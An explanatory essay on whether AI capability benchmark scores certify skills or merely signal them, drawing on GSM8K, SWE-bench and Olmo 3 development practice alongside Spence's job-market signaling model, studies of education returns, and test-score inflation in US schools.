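# Do AI capability benchmarks certify skills or only signal them?

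## What is a capability benchmark, and what can a score on it mean?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark that gave surveyors a reference point for elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). An AI benchmark similarly gives people a common reference point for comparing models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers compare scores before they choose one, and regulators rely on them too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) criticizes the benchmarks behind AI oversight for missing how models "perform for the test".

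Benchmarks had this kind of influence long before chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987, a US defence agency's speech-to-text benchmark showed the most advanced AI of the day doing no better than simple statistical methods. Funding then became scarce for about 25 years. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and opinion swung back.

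A high score could show a skill that carries over to other work, or it could mostly show preparation for the test. People have long asked the same about diplomas. In a well-known model by the economist Michael Spence, employers learn something true about a worker from a diploma even though the schooling taught the worker nothing useful. Whether a benchmark score can work like that depends on what goes into the score, which is easiest to see by looking at two actual tests.

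### A cookie question and a software bug

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a benchmark of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. To find how many cookies each person eats, a solver multiplies 4 by 24 to get 96, then divides by 16 to get 6. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

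To score a model, a program gives it each test question, lets it write out its working, extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of questions with a matching answer, so a model that gets 800 of 1,000 right scores 80. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) already used exact match in this way, and so does *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), with both a strict and a more flexible rule for finding the number. The program does not check the working, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

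SWE-bench looks much more like a job. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) filtered about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular open-source Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets a user's written complaint (195 words on average) and the project's whole codebase (some 438,000 lines). It has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, including at least one that failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96 percent, or about 45 tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, still treats this pass rule as standard and lists a growing number of successors with harder and longer tasks.

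Both benchmarks follow an old method, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems): researchers split the data in two, let people use the training half however they like, and rank the models on the test half. Statisticians would keep the test half locked away, but machine learning researchers post it online. Hardt thinks that benchmarks run this way worked for a long time, even though they shouldn't have.

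### Where scores steer the building of a model

A language model is a program with a very large number of parameters, which are values adjusted during training so that the program predicts text well. The developer first chooses which web pages, papers and code to train on, and in what proportions. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens. Many developers then add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised material such as maths and code. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good ones. The process produces many saved versions of the model, called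 checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to release.

Benchmark scores guide the choice at nearly all of these points. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed public record, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. To choose the pretraining data mix, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, and used the results to calculate which mix should do best. For the maths part of midtraining, they considered 25 data sources, ran 80 trials and kept five sources. One of the five raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points in its trial, and the score on MATH, a harder maths benchmark, by 10.4. During post-training, they shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark scores before testing the shortlist with informal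 "vibe-test" questions.

Other developers publish less, so outsiders can't tell how closely they follow the same routine. But *DataDecide* (2025) describes one part of it, testing data cheaply on small models, as common practice. It compares 25 collections of training text to measure how often results from small models lead to the right choice.

By the time the public sees a GSM8K score, then, the developer may have used that same score dozens of times to decide what the model should be. This isn't cheating. Data that helps with cookie problems may well help with other arithmetic, and the 10.4 points on MATH hint that it does. But it does mean that the score has stopped being an outsider's verdict. Ettinger and colleagues saw the danger and kept four benchmarks out of their decisions until release. That is a sensible precaution, though a weaker one than a test whose items the developer could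 not have seen, since all four were public. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, puts the wider difficulty bluntly: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." (Hill-climbing is the trade's word for pushing a score up step by step.)

### Four parts of a score

Suppose a model scores 80 on GSM8K. The table divides those points among four possible sources, using invented numbers for illustration.

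| Part of the score | Invented points | Where the points come from | What would take them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable capability | 52 | Ability that also helps on tasks outside the model's training and selection | Only a weaker model |
| Practice at the type of task | 17 | Familiarity with short arithmetic stories and their usual turns | A different kind of task that needs the same ability |
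| Memory of the items | 8 | Test questions or answers that the model met in training | New questions of the same type |
| Luck or faults in the test | 3 | Lucky guesses, wrong answer keys, quirks of the scoring program | Repeated runs and a corrected test |

Practice and memory together make up most of what people mean by "teaching to the test", but practice transfers further. A model that has only memorised a question about Beth's cookies fails when Beth bakes muffins in batches of ten. A model that has practised such questions solves the muffin version easily, but may still fail when the same arithmetic appears in a messy invoice. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in the training data, makes memorisation possible but doesn't necessarily raise the model's score.

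The border between practice and transferable capability is less clear. For one of their data sources, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. This is almost pure practice for MATH, but in a trial run the material raised scores by 13.9 points on GSM8K as well as 13.2 on MATH, so the benefit extended to at least one related test. Both tests consist of school maths problems, so we can't tell from these results how much further it extended.

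Luck and faults in a benchmark often have only a minor effect on scores. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors, though one of the three sample problems they printed seems to contain one. In it, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half the people drink three each, two people drink four each, and one drinks five. That makes 22 sodas out of 36 and leaves 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total and gets 11. With a key like that, a model would lose the point for calculating correctly but gain it for having memorised the key.

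Faults can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, sometimes by a lot. In one Olmo 3 trial, the team added special formatting markers for chat to the midtraining data, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. The model kept printing the markers in its output, and the score dropped mainly because the scoring program couldn't find the answers among them, not because the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic.

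Scores also vary by chance. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same models three times each and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.25 on MATH. The choice of questions adds more variation. If a model can solve 80 percent of all problems like those in GSM8K, its score on a random 1,000 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points.

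The four parts don't add up as neatly as the table suggests. A model may remember an answer it could also have worked out, which makes it unclear which part should get the point. Practice may help only if a model already has some capability to build on. The size of each part also depends on the order in which the parts are removed. The division is still useful because each part predicts a different kind of failure, which researchers can look for.

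### Three readings of a pass

Say a buyer requires 75 on GSM8K and the invented model clears the bar. What has the buyer learned?

A benchmark score may mean that the model has a particular skill. On this reading, the score is a certificate that supports a stated claim about what the model can do under stated conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives a formal version, in which a score justifies an inference about expected performance on a given problem, provided that the test items are a suitable sample of that problem. The resulting claim is modest. For GSM8K, it would be something like "solves most short English word problems of the sort this test's question writers produce". A buyer who wants exactly that needn't care whether the score comes from practice or from something deeper, because skill gained by practicing the buyer's own task is worth paying for. The buyer does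 have reason to care if the model memorized the answers, since the buyer's questions will be new.

Few people look at GSM8K just to learn how well a model solves grade-school word problems, though. They hope to learn about reasoning in general, or about some job unlike the test. They are reading the score as a signal, meaning evidence of an ability that the test itself does not exercise. In economics, a signal is something observable and costly that is informative because it costs able senders less than others. Much of the interest in benchmarks is in what they signal. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, holds that a good benchmark addresses more than whether AI can do the specific task.

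Most of the overreach happens when people use a benchmark score to support claims about a general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object that people base claims about "language understanding" in general on a finite and rather arbitrary set of tasks. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that promises to hold everything in the world but has rooms for arbitrary categories, such as carrots. Claims about a general ability need construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody can check this by comparing scores with the ability itself because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, a capability can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists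 indirect checks, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability and whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of different ones.

A model may also pass only through practice and memorization. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on any task that looks different from the test.

A score that is only a signal of an ability can still be accurate, even very accurate, even if the test doesn't exercise that ability. Imagine a law firm that has tried out 50 models and found that the ones with the best GSM8K scores nearly always draft the best contracts. Drafting a contract doesn't involve solving math word problems like GSM8K's, and drilling a model on them might do nothing for its drafting. The firm would still choose well by going on the score. But this works only while high scores and good drafting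 go together. If developers of weak models find an easy way to raise GSM8K scores, the firm's rule will stop working, and the firm won't be able to tell from the scores alone.

### Level and rank

Saying that a model solves 80 percent of grade-school word problems is a claim about its level, while saying that it solves them better than another model is a claim about its rank. People often move from one claim to the other, but evidence can support one without supporting the other.

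Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the clearest case of model rankings carrying over between datasets when accuracy scores do not. For years, image recognition researchers tested their designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Popular models rank in largely the same order there as on the far bigger ImageNet. When researchers built a deliberately messy dataset that resembled ImageNet in little but size, and trained the well-known designs on it from scratch, the models again ranked in the same order. Their accuracy scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets. This could happen if, for example, practice at the test added ten points to every model's score, which would overstate each model's level without changing the ranking.

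Scores can also show roughly how well two models do without showing which is better. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 57.6 on GPQA before its final stage of training and 58.1 after it. The score varies by about 1.5 points from run to run, so the difference is too small to tell which version is better at those questions, but both clearly score near 58.

The finding that model rankings are stable may not hold for language models. Older comparisons trained every model on the same data, and *Position* (2025) warns that rankings are stable only under that condition. Today's models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed data, so one may have had far more practice for a test than another. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a worse student who prepared well beats a better student who didn't. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training just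 before the test. On combined leaderboards, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

Whether a model's rank or its level matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two sets of training text needs to know only how the resulting models rank. *Signal and Noise* (2025) studies this use across 465 models and 30 benchmarks, and finds that the order of small models is more likely to hold for large ones on benchmarks where the gaps between models are wide compared with the random variation. A hospital that wants a model to calculate doses without supervision needs to know the level, because even the best of ten models could get every fifth dose wrong.

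## How do economists tell signaling from learning in education?

In most studies, an extra year of school goes with roughly 10 percent higher earnings. Economists have two main explanations. Human capital theory, which Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker developed in the early 1960s, holds that employers pay educated workers more because schooling makes them more productive. Human capital is the skill that education or training creates, and people who learn easily gain more of it for the same effort, so they tend to stay in school longer. The signaling view holds that able people stay longer to show employers an ability they already had.

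Most economists accept that schooling both teaches skills and signals ability, but they disagree about the proportions. A government that pays for more schooling gets a more productive workforce if human capital theory is right, but if signaling theory is right, it mostly gets people spending more years in school to compete for the same jobs.

### Spence's example

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, starts with an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Less able workers would produce 1 unit of output and able workers 2. The employer can see each applicant's level of education, y. Education costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. In this example, education doesn't increase anyone's output.

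Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, will produce 2 and that everyone else will produce 1, and sets wages to match. Nobody will then choose an amount between zero and y*, since it costs something and earns nothing. Nobody will go beyond y* either. Each worker therefore compares two options, which look like this if the employer requires 1.5 units:

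| Worker | Wage without education | Wage minus cost with 1.5 units | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No education |
| Able | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1.5 units |

Less able workers won't meet the education requirement, y*, if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* has to be above 1. Able workers will meet it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* has to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

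The employer now hires people and watches them work. Every educated worker produces 2 and every uneducated worker produces 1, as expected, so the employer keeps the same wages and the next group of applicants faces the same choice. Spence calls beliefs like these self-confirming. Education doesn't cause the difference in output, but an employer who had seen that difference without exception for 40 years could easily conclude that it does.

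The requirement is somewhat arbitrary. A requirement of 1.1 sorts workers just as well as one of 1.9, but the higher one costs each able worker another 0.4. Signaling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are able and the employer ignores education, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With signaling, the less able earn 1, and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Able workers can gain from signaling when they are scarce. If only one worker in five is able, everyone earns 1.2 without signaling, while an able worker facing a requirement of 1.1 keeps 1.45 with it.

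All of this depends on the signal costing able workers less than it costs the less able. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer couldn't tell them apart. Even with the right costs, signaling may fail if education comes only in certain amounts. Suppose that schools sell only 1 or 3 units. Able workers wouldn't buy three units, which would cost them 1.5 for a raise of 1, and one unit costs too little to deter the less able.

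An education requirement can also persist after it stops being useful. Suppose half the workers are able, everyone gets 0.4 units of education, and the employer pays 1.5 to people who have it and 1 to anyone who doesn't. After the cost of their education, the less able keep 1.1 and the able keep 1.3. Both would get only 1 without the education, so everyone keeps meeting the requirement even though the employer can't use it to tell the two groups apart.

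### Why wages alone can't settle it

Wages, schooling and output could be identical to those in Spence's example even if education created all of the difference in output. In this version, everyone starts out producing 1, and 1.5 units of schooling raises a person's output to 2. Workers differ only in how easily they learn, and their schooling costs are the same as before. Quick learners go to school because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1. Slow learners don't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5.

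The same problem arises in more realistic models. *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education* (Kaymak, 2025) analyzes a model with a continuous range of abilities, in which employers gradually learn each worker's ability. Given people's schooling choices, wages at each level of schooling and ability are the same however strong the signaling motive is.

The signaling and human capital explanations predict different outcomes only when something interferes with people's choices about schooling. If a law forced a slow learner through 1.5 units of school, that person would still produce 1 in Spence's example but 2 in the human capital version. So economists look for cases in which a law, a date or an arbitrary cutoff changes someone's education for reasons unrelated to ability.

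*Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning* (Graetz, 2017) describes two findings that count against the extreme positions. One comes from Sweden, where men took cognitive tests for compulsory military enlistment. Their test dates varied more or less by accident, so some had spent a few more days in school than others. Ten extra school days raised scores by 1 percent of a standard deviation, while extra days outside school had almost no effect. The gain from school is small but would add up over several years, and pure signaling theory predicts no gain at all.

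The other finding is Kelly Bedard's suggestive evidence from US data that more students drop out of high school when university becomes easier to enter. Signaling theory predicts this, but pure human capital theory doesn't. When universities expand, some able students who would have stopped at a high school diploma go on to a degree, so employers think less of people who have only the diploma. Some weaker students had been finishing high school mainly so that employers would mistake them for those abler students, and they now have less reason to finish.

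### Students who barely pass

In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) tried to isolate the value of the diploma itself. In Florida and Texas, students had to pass an exit exam to graduate. A student who just passes has learned about as much as one who just fails, but is much more likely to get the diploma. Clark and Martorell reasoned that if the students who just pass later earn more, employers must be paying for the signal, since the diploma itself can't make anyone better at a job.

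The researchers focused on students taking the exam at the end of twelfth grade, because failing then was most likely to leave them without a diploma. Passing raised the chance of getting a diploma by only about 50 percentage points, since some who failed had exemptions and some who passed missed other requirements. The researchers scaled up the difference in earnings to account for this. They estimated that the diploma's effect on earnings was within 1 percent of zero, and they could rule out effects larger than about 7 percent. In ordinary comparisons, workers with diplomas earn 10 to 20 percent more than those without, so most of that premium probably reflects other differences between the two groups.

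Graetz objects to the logic of the design, whatever the result. Employers don't see exam scores, so they pay an applicant who barely passed according to what they believe about diploma holders in general. If diploma holders on average know more because they studied harder, and that knowledge is useful at work, a student who barely passed is paid partly for what the others learned. Pay would therefore jump at the cutoff even if schooling worked entirely by building skills.

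Graetz makes the point with a simple equation in which productivity equals a × knowledge + b × talent. Knowledge comes from studying, and talented people find studying easier. Setting b to zero gives pure human capital theory, and setting a to zero gives pure signaling. In both cases diploma holders are more productive on average, so employers pay them more. The jump at the cutoff therefore measures how much productivity employers infer from the diploma, but it doesn't measure whether school produced that productivity. Graetz and a coauthor claimed the opposite in an early draft of their study of British degree grades, before noticing the mistake.

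The near-zero result means that employers either learned little from these students' diplomas or already had the same information from somewhere else. Clark suspects that employers learn a good deal from interviews and references, and that they discount diplomas because applicants can lie about having one. The result does not show whether the students' years in school made them more productive.

### What employers find out later

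Employers can rely less on a diploma once they have seen a graduate's work. Graetz cites a study of Latin honors at American universities, in which graduates just above the cutoff earned more than those just below it for two years, but not in the third. Presumably their employers had found out by then how good they were.

To measure this learning more widely, economists use information that employers lack. Participants in a long-running US survey took the military's aptitude test when they were young, and the survey then followed their careers. If employers can't see ability at first, aptitude scores should do little to predict starting pay. As employers watch people work, the scores should predict pay better, and years of schooling should matter less.

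Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, study Americans born between 1957 and 1964. They find that scoring one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test is associated with almost no extra pay at the start of a career, but about 17 percent more in the long run. The pay premium for each year of schooling falls from about 11 percent to a little under 6 percent.

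The faster employers learn how able their workers are, the less signaling can be worth. Someone who spends years in school only to look able has to recover the cost before the employer finds out. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimates that employers' initial errors about workers shrink by half within three years, and concludes that signaling accounts for less than a quarter of the gains from schooling under a wide range of assumptions. This limit depends heavily on those assumptions, especially how much people discount future income. Graetz cites the same paper for a ceiling of 15 percent under reasonable assumptions, while Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, cites it for 45 percent under the assumptions most favorable to signaling.

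Employers may also no longer learn that fast. Using aptitude scores, Ablay and Lange estimate that employers' errors take about eight years to halve for Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Slower learning gives a signal more time to raise wages, so a limit based on the older group may be too low for the younger one.

A more basic objection is that signaling isn't always weak when employers quickly learn how able workers are. Huntington-Klein points to evidence that a college education can reveal ability quite accurately from the start, through information such as test scores and club memberships. Employers would then have little left to discover, however much of the degree's value came from signaling. Employers' first impressions can also become true, because if they give the best training to the people they think are able, someone they overrated at 22 may really be more productive at 30.

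Huntington-Klein gives the example of a leading economics and business program in Colombia that cut its required coursework. Its graduates then earned less early in their careers. They may have been worse at the work because they missed useful material, or they may only have done worse on the written exams that top employers in the region used to test applicants on that material. To tell which, a researcher would have to know whether the material was useful on the job.

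Huntington-Klein concludes that data can rule out pure signaling and pure human capital, but can never establish the proportions of each. That seems right as a warning about any single estimate of the split. It goes a bit far if it means every mix is equally plausible, because some mixes require much odder assumptions than others.

### Estimates of the mix

*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2021) uses a change in Norway's compulsory schooling laws. Suppose a new law makes someone stay in school for another year. An employer who knows about the law won't take the extra year as a sign of ability, since the person had no choice, and will pay only for what the person learned in it. An employer who doesn't know about the law will also pay for the apparent ability. The difference in pay is the part of the return to schooling that comes from signaling.

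Aryal and colleagues assume that only employers in central municipalities knew about the reform. They estimate that a year of school raised pay by 7.9 percent, with 70 percent of the gain coming from higher productivity and 30 percent from signaling. The reliability of this split depends on whether they are right about which employers knew.

Kaymak compares occupations instead, using data on 2,588 American men, and finds that abler people tend to enter occupations whose workers have more schooling than their ability would predict. That fits human capital theory better than signaling, since able people gain most where schooling is most productive. If signaling were the main reason for schooling, able people should avoid occupations where employers rely heavily on educational credentials, because they would have to stay in school longest to stand out from everyone else.

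The resulting model gives signaling a weight of 23 percent and human capital a weight of 77 percent in decisions about schooling. An additional year of school raises productivity by 6.4 percent, and signaling adds another 2.4 percent to pay, so signaling accounts for 27 percent of the total gain in pay. Kaymak calculates that if employers could see ability directly, people would spend less time in school and the average worker would gain the equivalent of 7.6 percent of lifetime earnings.

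These figures are less precise than they look. Kaymak's method relies on differences in how fast employers learn in two broad groups of occupations. The estimated speeds are 0.19 and 0.33, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.11, which are too imprecise to establish that the speeds differ. Kaymak and Lange also use the same American survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. The Norwegian estimate is more independent and is close to theirs.

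Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, puts the signaling share far higher, at around 80 percent, in the 2018 book *The Case Against Education*. One of Caplan's main arguments is the sheepskin effect, named after the material once used for diplomas. *The Present Value of a Sheepskin*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, explains that a typical year of education pays very little and most of the reward comes from finishing a degree. Colleges are unlikely to save nearly all the useful teaching for the last year, so it's more likely that employers see finishing as a sign of the right kind of person.

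There are other explanations, though. Caplan has acknowledged that a course of study could in principle be like a car, barely drivable until it has all four tires. Graetz mentions the possibility that students find out along the way how much they are getting from school, and those getting little drop out. The people who finish would then be the ones who had learned most. The Florida and Texas results show how much of an apparent diploma premium can disappear once the people compared are really alike, at least among students near the bottom of the class.

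Marginal Revolution's *Education isn't mainly about signalling* (2008), published a decade before Caplan's book, gives a blunter reply to the signaling view. It argues that if employers can often find out how good someone is within months, people shouldn't need years of school to prove it. The post suggests that education mainly gives people more productive habits, which would count as human capital even if no exam measured them.

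Employers learn more slowly about younger workers, which weakens this reply somewhat. But Caplan's estimate of signaling's share, 80 percent, is still well above the 45 percent that Huntington-Klein gives as the most generous reading of Lange. The best-supported guess seems to be roughly a quarter to a third, though it rests on a few datasets and a lot of modeling. Ablay and Lange, who put the share at 25 percent at most, call the evidence for their conclusion thin.

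### When much hangs on a test

Even if schooling mostly builds skill, test scores and skill may not rise by the same amount. The studies above mostly measure education in years, but schools also decide what to teach in those years. When an exam determines a school's funding or its students' futures, the school has good reason to focus on what is likely to be on the exam.

A math test can include only a few dozen questions from a whole year's work. The score is a fair guide to the rest of that work as long as students know the tested and untested material about equally well. If teachers notice that the test always covers the area of rectangles and never that of irregular shapes, they can raise scores by drilling rectangles. This can cause score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure.

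Researchers check whether a rise in math scores reflects learning by looking at a second math test that has no consequences for the school and that nobody has prepared for. If students have become better at math, they should improve on both tests. If they improve much less on the second, most of the gain on the first was probably specific to that test.

Daniel Koretz and colleagues tried this in 1991 in a large American school district that had recently changed its standardized test. Third-graders' math scores fell by about half a school year when the new test came in, then climbed back over the next few years. The researchers gave some students the old test again, and scores were about half a school year lower than when the district was using it. Students had apparently become better at the new test and worse at the old one, with little sign that they knew more math overall.

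In the 1990s, Kentucky gave schools cash rewards or penalties based on their results on a new state test. Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared those results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples students and has no consequences for their schools. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while federal scores didn't rise at all. In math, the federal gains over four years were about a quarter of the state gains, at 0.17 versus 0.61 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.13 versus 0.52 in eighth grade.

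From 1996–97, Chicago required students in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and it put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students met the national norm in reading. Brian Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores rose sharply compared with both the district's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But among younger students, the policy produced no gain on a state exam that had no such consequences. Older students' gains seem to have carried over to that exam more.

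Jacob also looked at answers to individual questions and traced the gains to test-specific skills and to students trying harder. Some of the schools' other responses had little to do with teaching the tested subjects well. Schools placed more students in special education, held more back before the grades where the test counted, and shifted time away from science and social studies.

Texas required students to pass a state test to graduate from high school and rated schools by the results. Stephen Klein and colleagues found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) that gains on the state test in the 1990s were several times as large as gains on the federal test. Texas fourth-graders improved more in math on the federal test than fourth-graders nationwide, so part of their gain on the state test carried over. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade math, Texas improved about as much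 as the rest of the country.

Klein and colleagues also found that the gap between white students and Black and Hispanic students narrowed a great deal on the state test but not on the federal one. If the federal results are right, state scores were inflated more for some groups than for others, which distorts comparisons between groups as well as the overall level.

A second test can miss real gains. Students may not try very hard on the federal test because nothing depends on the result, but that would lower their scores every year, and it could hide a gain only if their effort kept falling as their knowledge grew. Differences in content are a more serious problem. If the state test covers fractions heavily and the federal one doesn't, the federal test would mostly miss real progress in fractions. That progress is still worth having, but it doesn't show that students have become better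 at math in general.

Researchers can reuse several of these methods on AI models, including giving a second test that nobody prepared for, training on one kind of task and testing on another, and tracking performance on the job. Spence's cost condition would hold only if a high score cost less for the developer of a better model, and it is unclear whether it does.

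## When does a benchmark score work as a signal of a model's ability?

In Spence's job market, workers pay for their own education and employers use it to judge them. In the market for AI models, the developer pays for the preparation and publishes the score, while buyers, investors and regulators use the score to judge the model. The developer knows much more about the model than they do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists what each party can observe: a developer has its internal test results and user data; buyers have published scores, news coverage and their own experience; and regulators rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports. The paper treats a model's capabilities as a credence good, something whose quality customers can't easily judge even after paying for it, like a car repair.

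Buyers seem to use scores mainly to compare models and to rule some out. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), every participant compared models by their benchmark scores, but few took a score as an absolute measure of quality. Participants were more likely to lose interest in a model because of a bad score than to be persuaded by a good one.

### Two developers and a pass mark

This example applies Spence's numbers to two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Buyers pay 2 for a model that passes a certain benchmark and 1 for one that doesn't. A model needs 1.5 units of preparation to pass.

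Suppose first that the preparation builds general ability. Both models start out worth 1 to buyers, and 1.5 units of preparation make either one worth 2. Alder's model learns quickly, so each unit costs Alder 0.5, while Birch pays 1. Alder spends 0.75 and is left with 1.25, more than the 1 it would get without preparing. Birch would be left with only 0.5, so it doesn't prepare its model.

Now suppose the preparation builds nothing that buyers can use. Alder's model was worth 2 from the start and Birch's was worth 1. If the costs are the same as before, Alder and Birch make the same decisions. Only Alder's model passes, and buyers who pay extra for it get the better model, even though the preparation didn't improve it.

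Finally, suppose someone leaks the answers, and training on them costs either developer 0.2 per unit. The models are still worth 2 and 1, but each developer now has to spend only 0.3 to pass. Both pass, so buyers can't tell from the scores which model is better.

| What preparation does | Alder's cost | Birch's cost | Who passes | What a buyer can infer from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds general ability | 0.75 | 1.5 | Alder | The model is worth 2 because of the preparation |
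| Builds nothing, but costs the stronger model less | 0.75 | 1.5 | Alder | The model is worth 2 and always was |
| Teaches leaked answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | Both | Nothing |

Buyers would eventually learn of the leak. If the two kinds of model are equally common, buyers would then pay only 1.5 for a model that passes. Each developer would still net 1.2 by passing, compared with 1 by failing, so the test would persist, like the useless education requirement in Spence's model.

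Raising the pass mark wouldn't separate the models, because both developers have the same costs and would give up at the same point, when 5 units of preparation cost as much as the extra 1 they earn by passing. Even low costs could separate the models if they differed between developers. If the leaked answers cost Alder 0.1 per unit and Birch 0.2, any pass mark between 5 and 10 units would separate the models again. A real benchmark may not be able to set its pass mark that high, since no model can score above 100 percent.

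As with schooling, whether the preparation created Alder's lead or only revealed it matters mainly to people deciding whether to pay for more preparation.

### What it costs to raise a score

The evidence on whether stronger models are cheaper to prepare is indirect. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of improving a model's answers to roughly 15,000 benchmark questions. The estimates come from a family of 4-billion-parameter models whose makers varied the amount of pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward). At the paper's prices, pretraining on 160 billion tokens costs about $13,000, while fine-tuning on 100,000 examples costs about $20. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve answers on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and pretraining on only 14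 percent.

This counts against the cost condition, because an example answer costs about the same whoever buys it. But the cost of a point also depends on how many examples the model needs. A stronger model may need fewer, or it may need more if it already has the easy points and only the hard ones are left. Haupt and colleagues studied models of a single size, so their figures can't show which is true.

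Developers also differ in how much they gain from a high score. In Spence's example, every worker gets the same raise for the same diploma. A company with hundreds of millions of users may earn far more from a record score than a small laboratory would, so it may be willing to spend more to raise a weaker model's score. That score would then partly reflect how much the company expected to gain.

Haupt and colleagues also ask how a benchmark designer should weight questions, given that developers will chase the points. For a single question, their answer is

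weight = w × x / (x + r × s),

where w is the value to society of better performance on the question, x is how cheaply a developer can improve it, s is the random variation in results, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. A question that is cheap to improve and gives steady results should get its full value, w. If r × s equals x, it should get half. Cheap improvement counts in a question's favor here because the model assumes that better performance on the question is worth having in itself. With leaked answers, that assumption fails, and the questions that are cheapest to improve are the ones to distrust.

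Developers can all end up cheating, and worse off for it, even when all of them would rather not. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, includes a game in which each developer decides how much benchmark data to put into training. A developer gains in proportion to how far it exceeds the others' average. It loses a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the data it uses, partly because such data can make the model worse at other things, and it risks getting caught. If adding data loses a developer at least as much as it gains, nobody uses any. If the gain is large enough to offset all the losses and the risk, all developers use the same amount. Nobody is then above average, so they all bear the losses and the risk without gaining anything. The game assumes that all developers face the same losses, as Alder and Birch do after the leak.

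On a leaderboard that combines many tests, a stronger model might keep some advantage even when developers game the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a developer with a limited budget for training on the test datasets. Training on each dataset uses part of the budget and can raise the model's score there by a limited amount, and the developer wants to know whether the budget covers enough datasets to reach first place. A model that starts near the top should usually need to train on fewer datasets. The best model could then win by gaming, and the ranking would still be right even though every score was too high.

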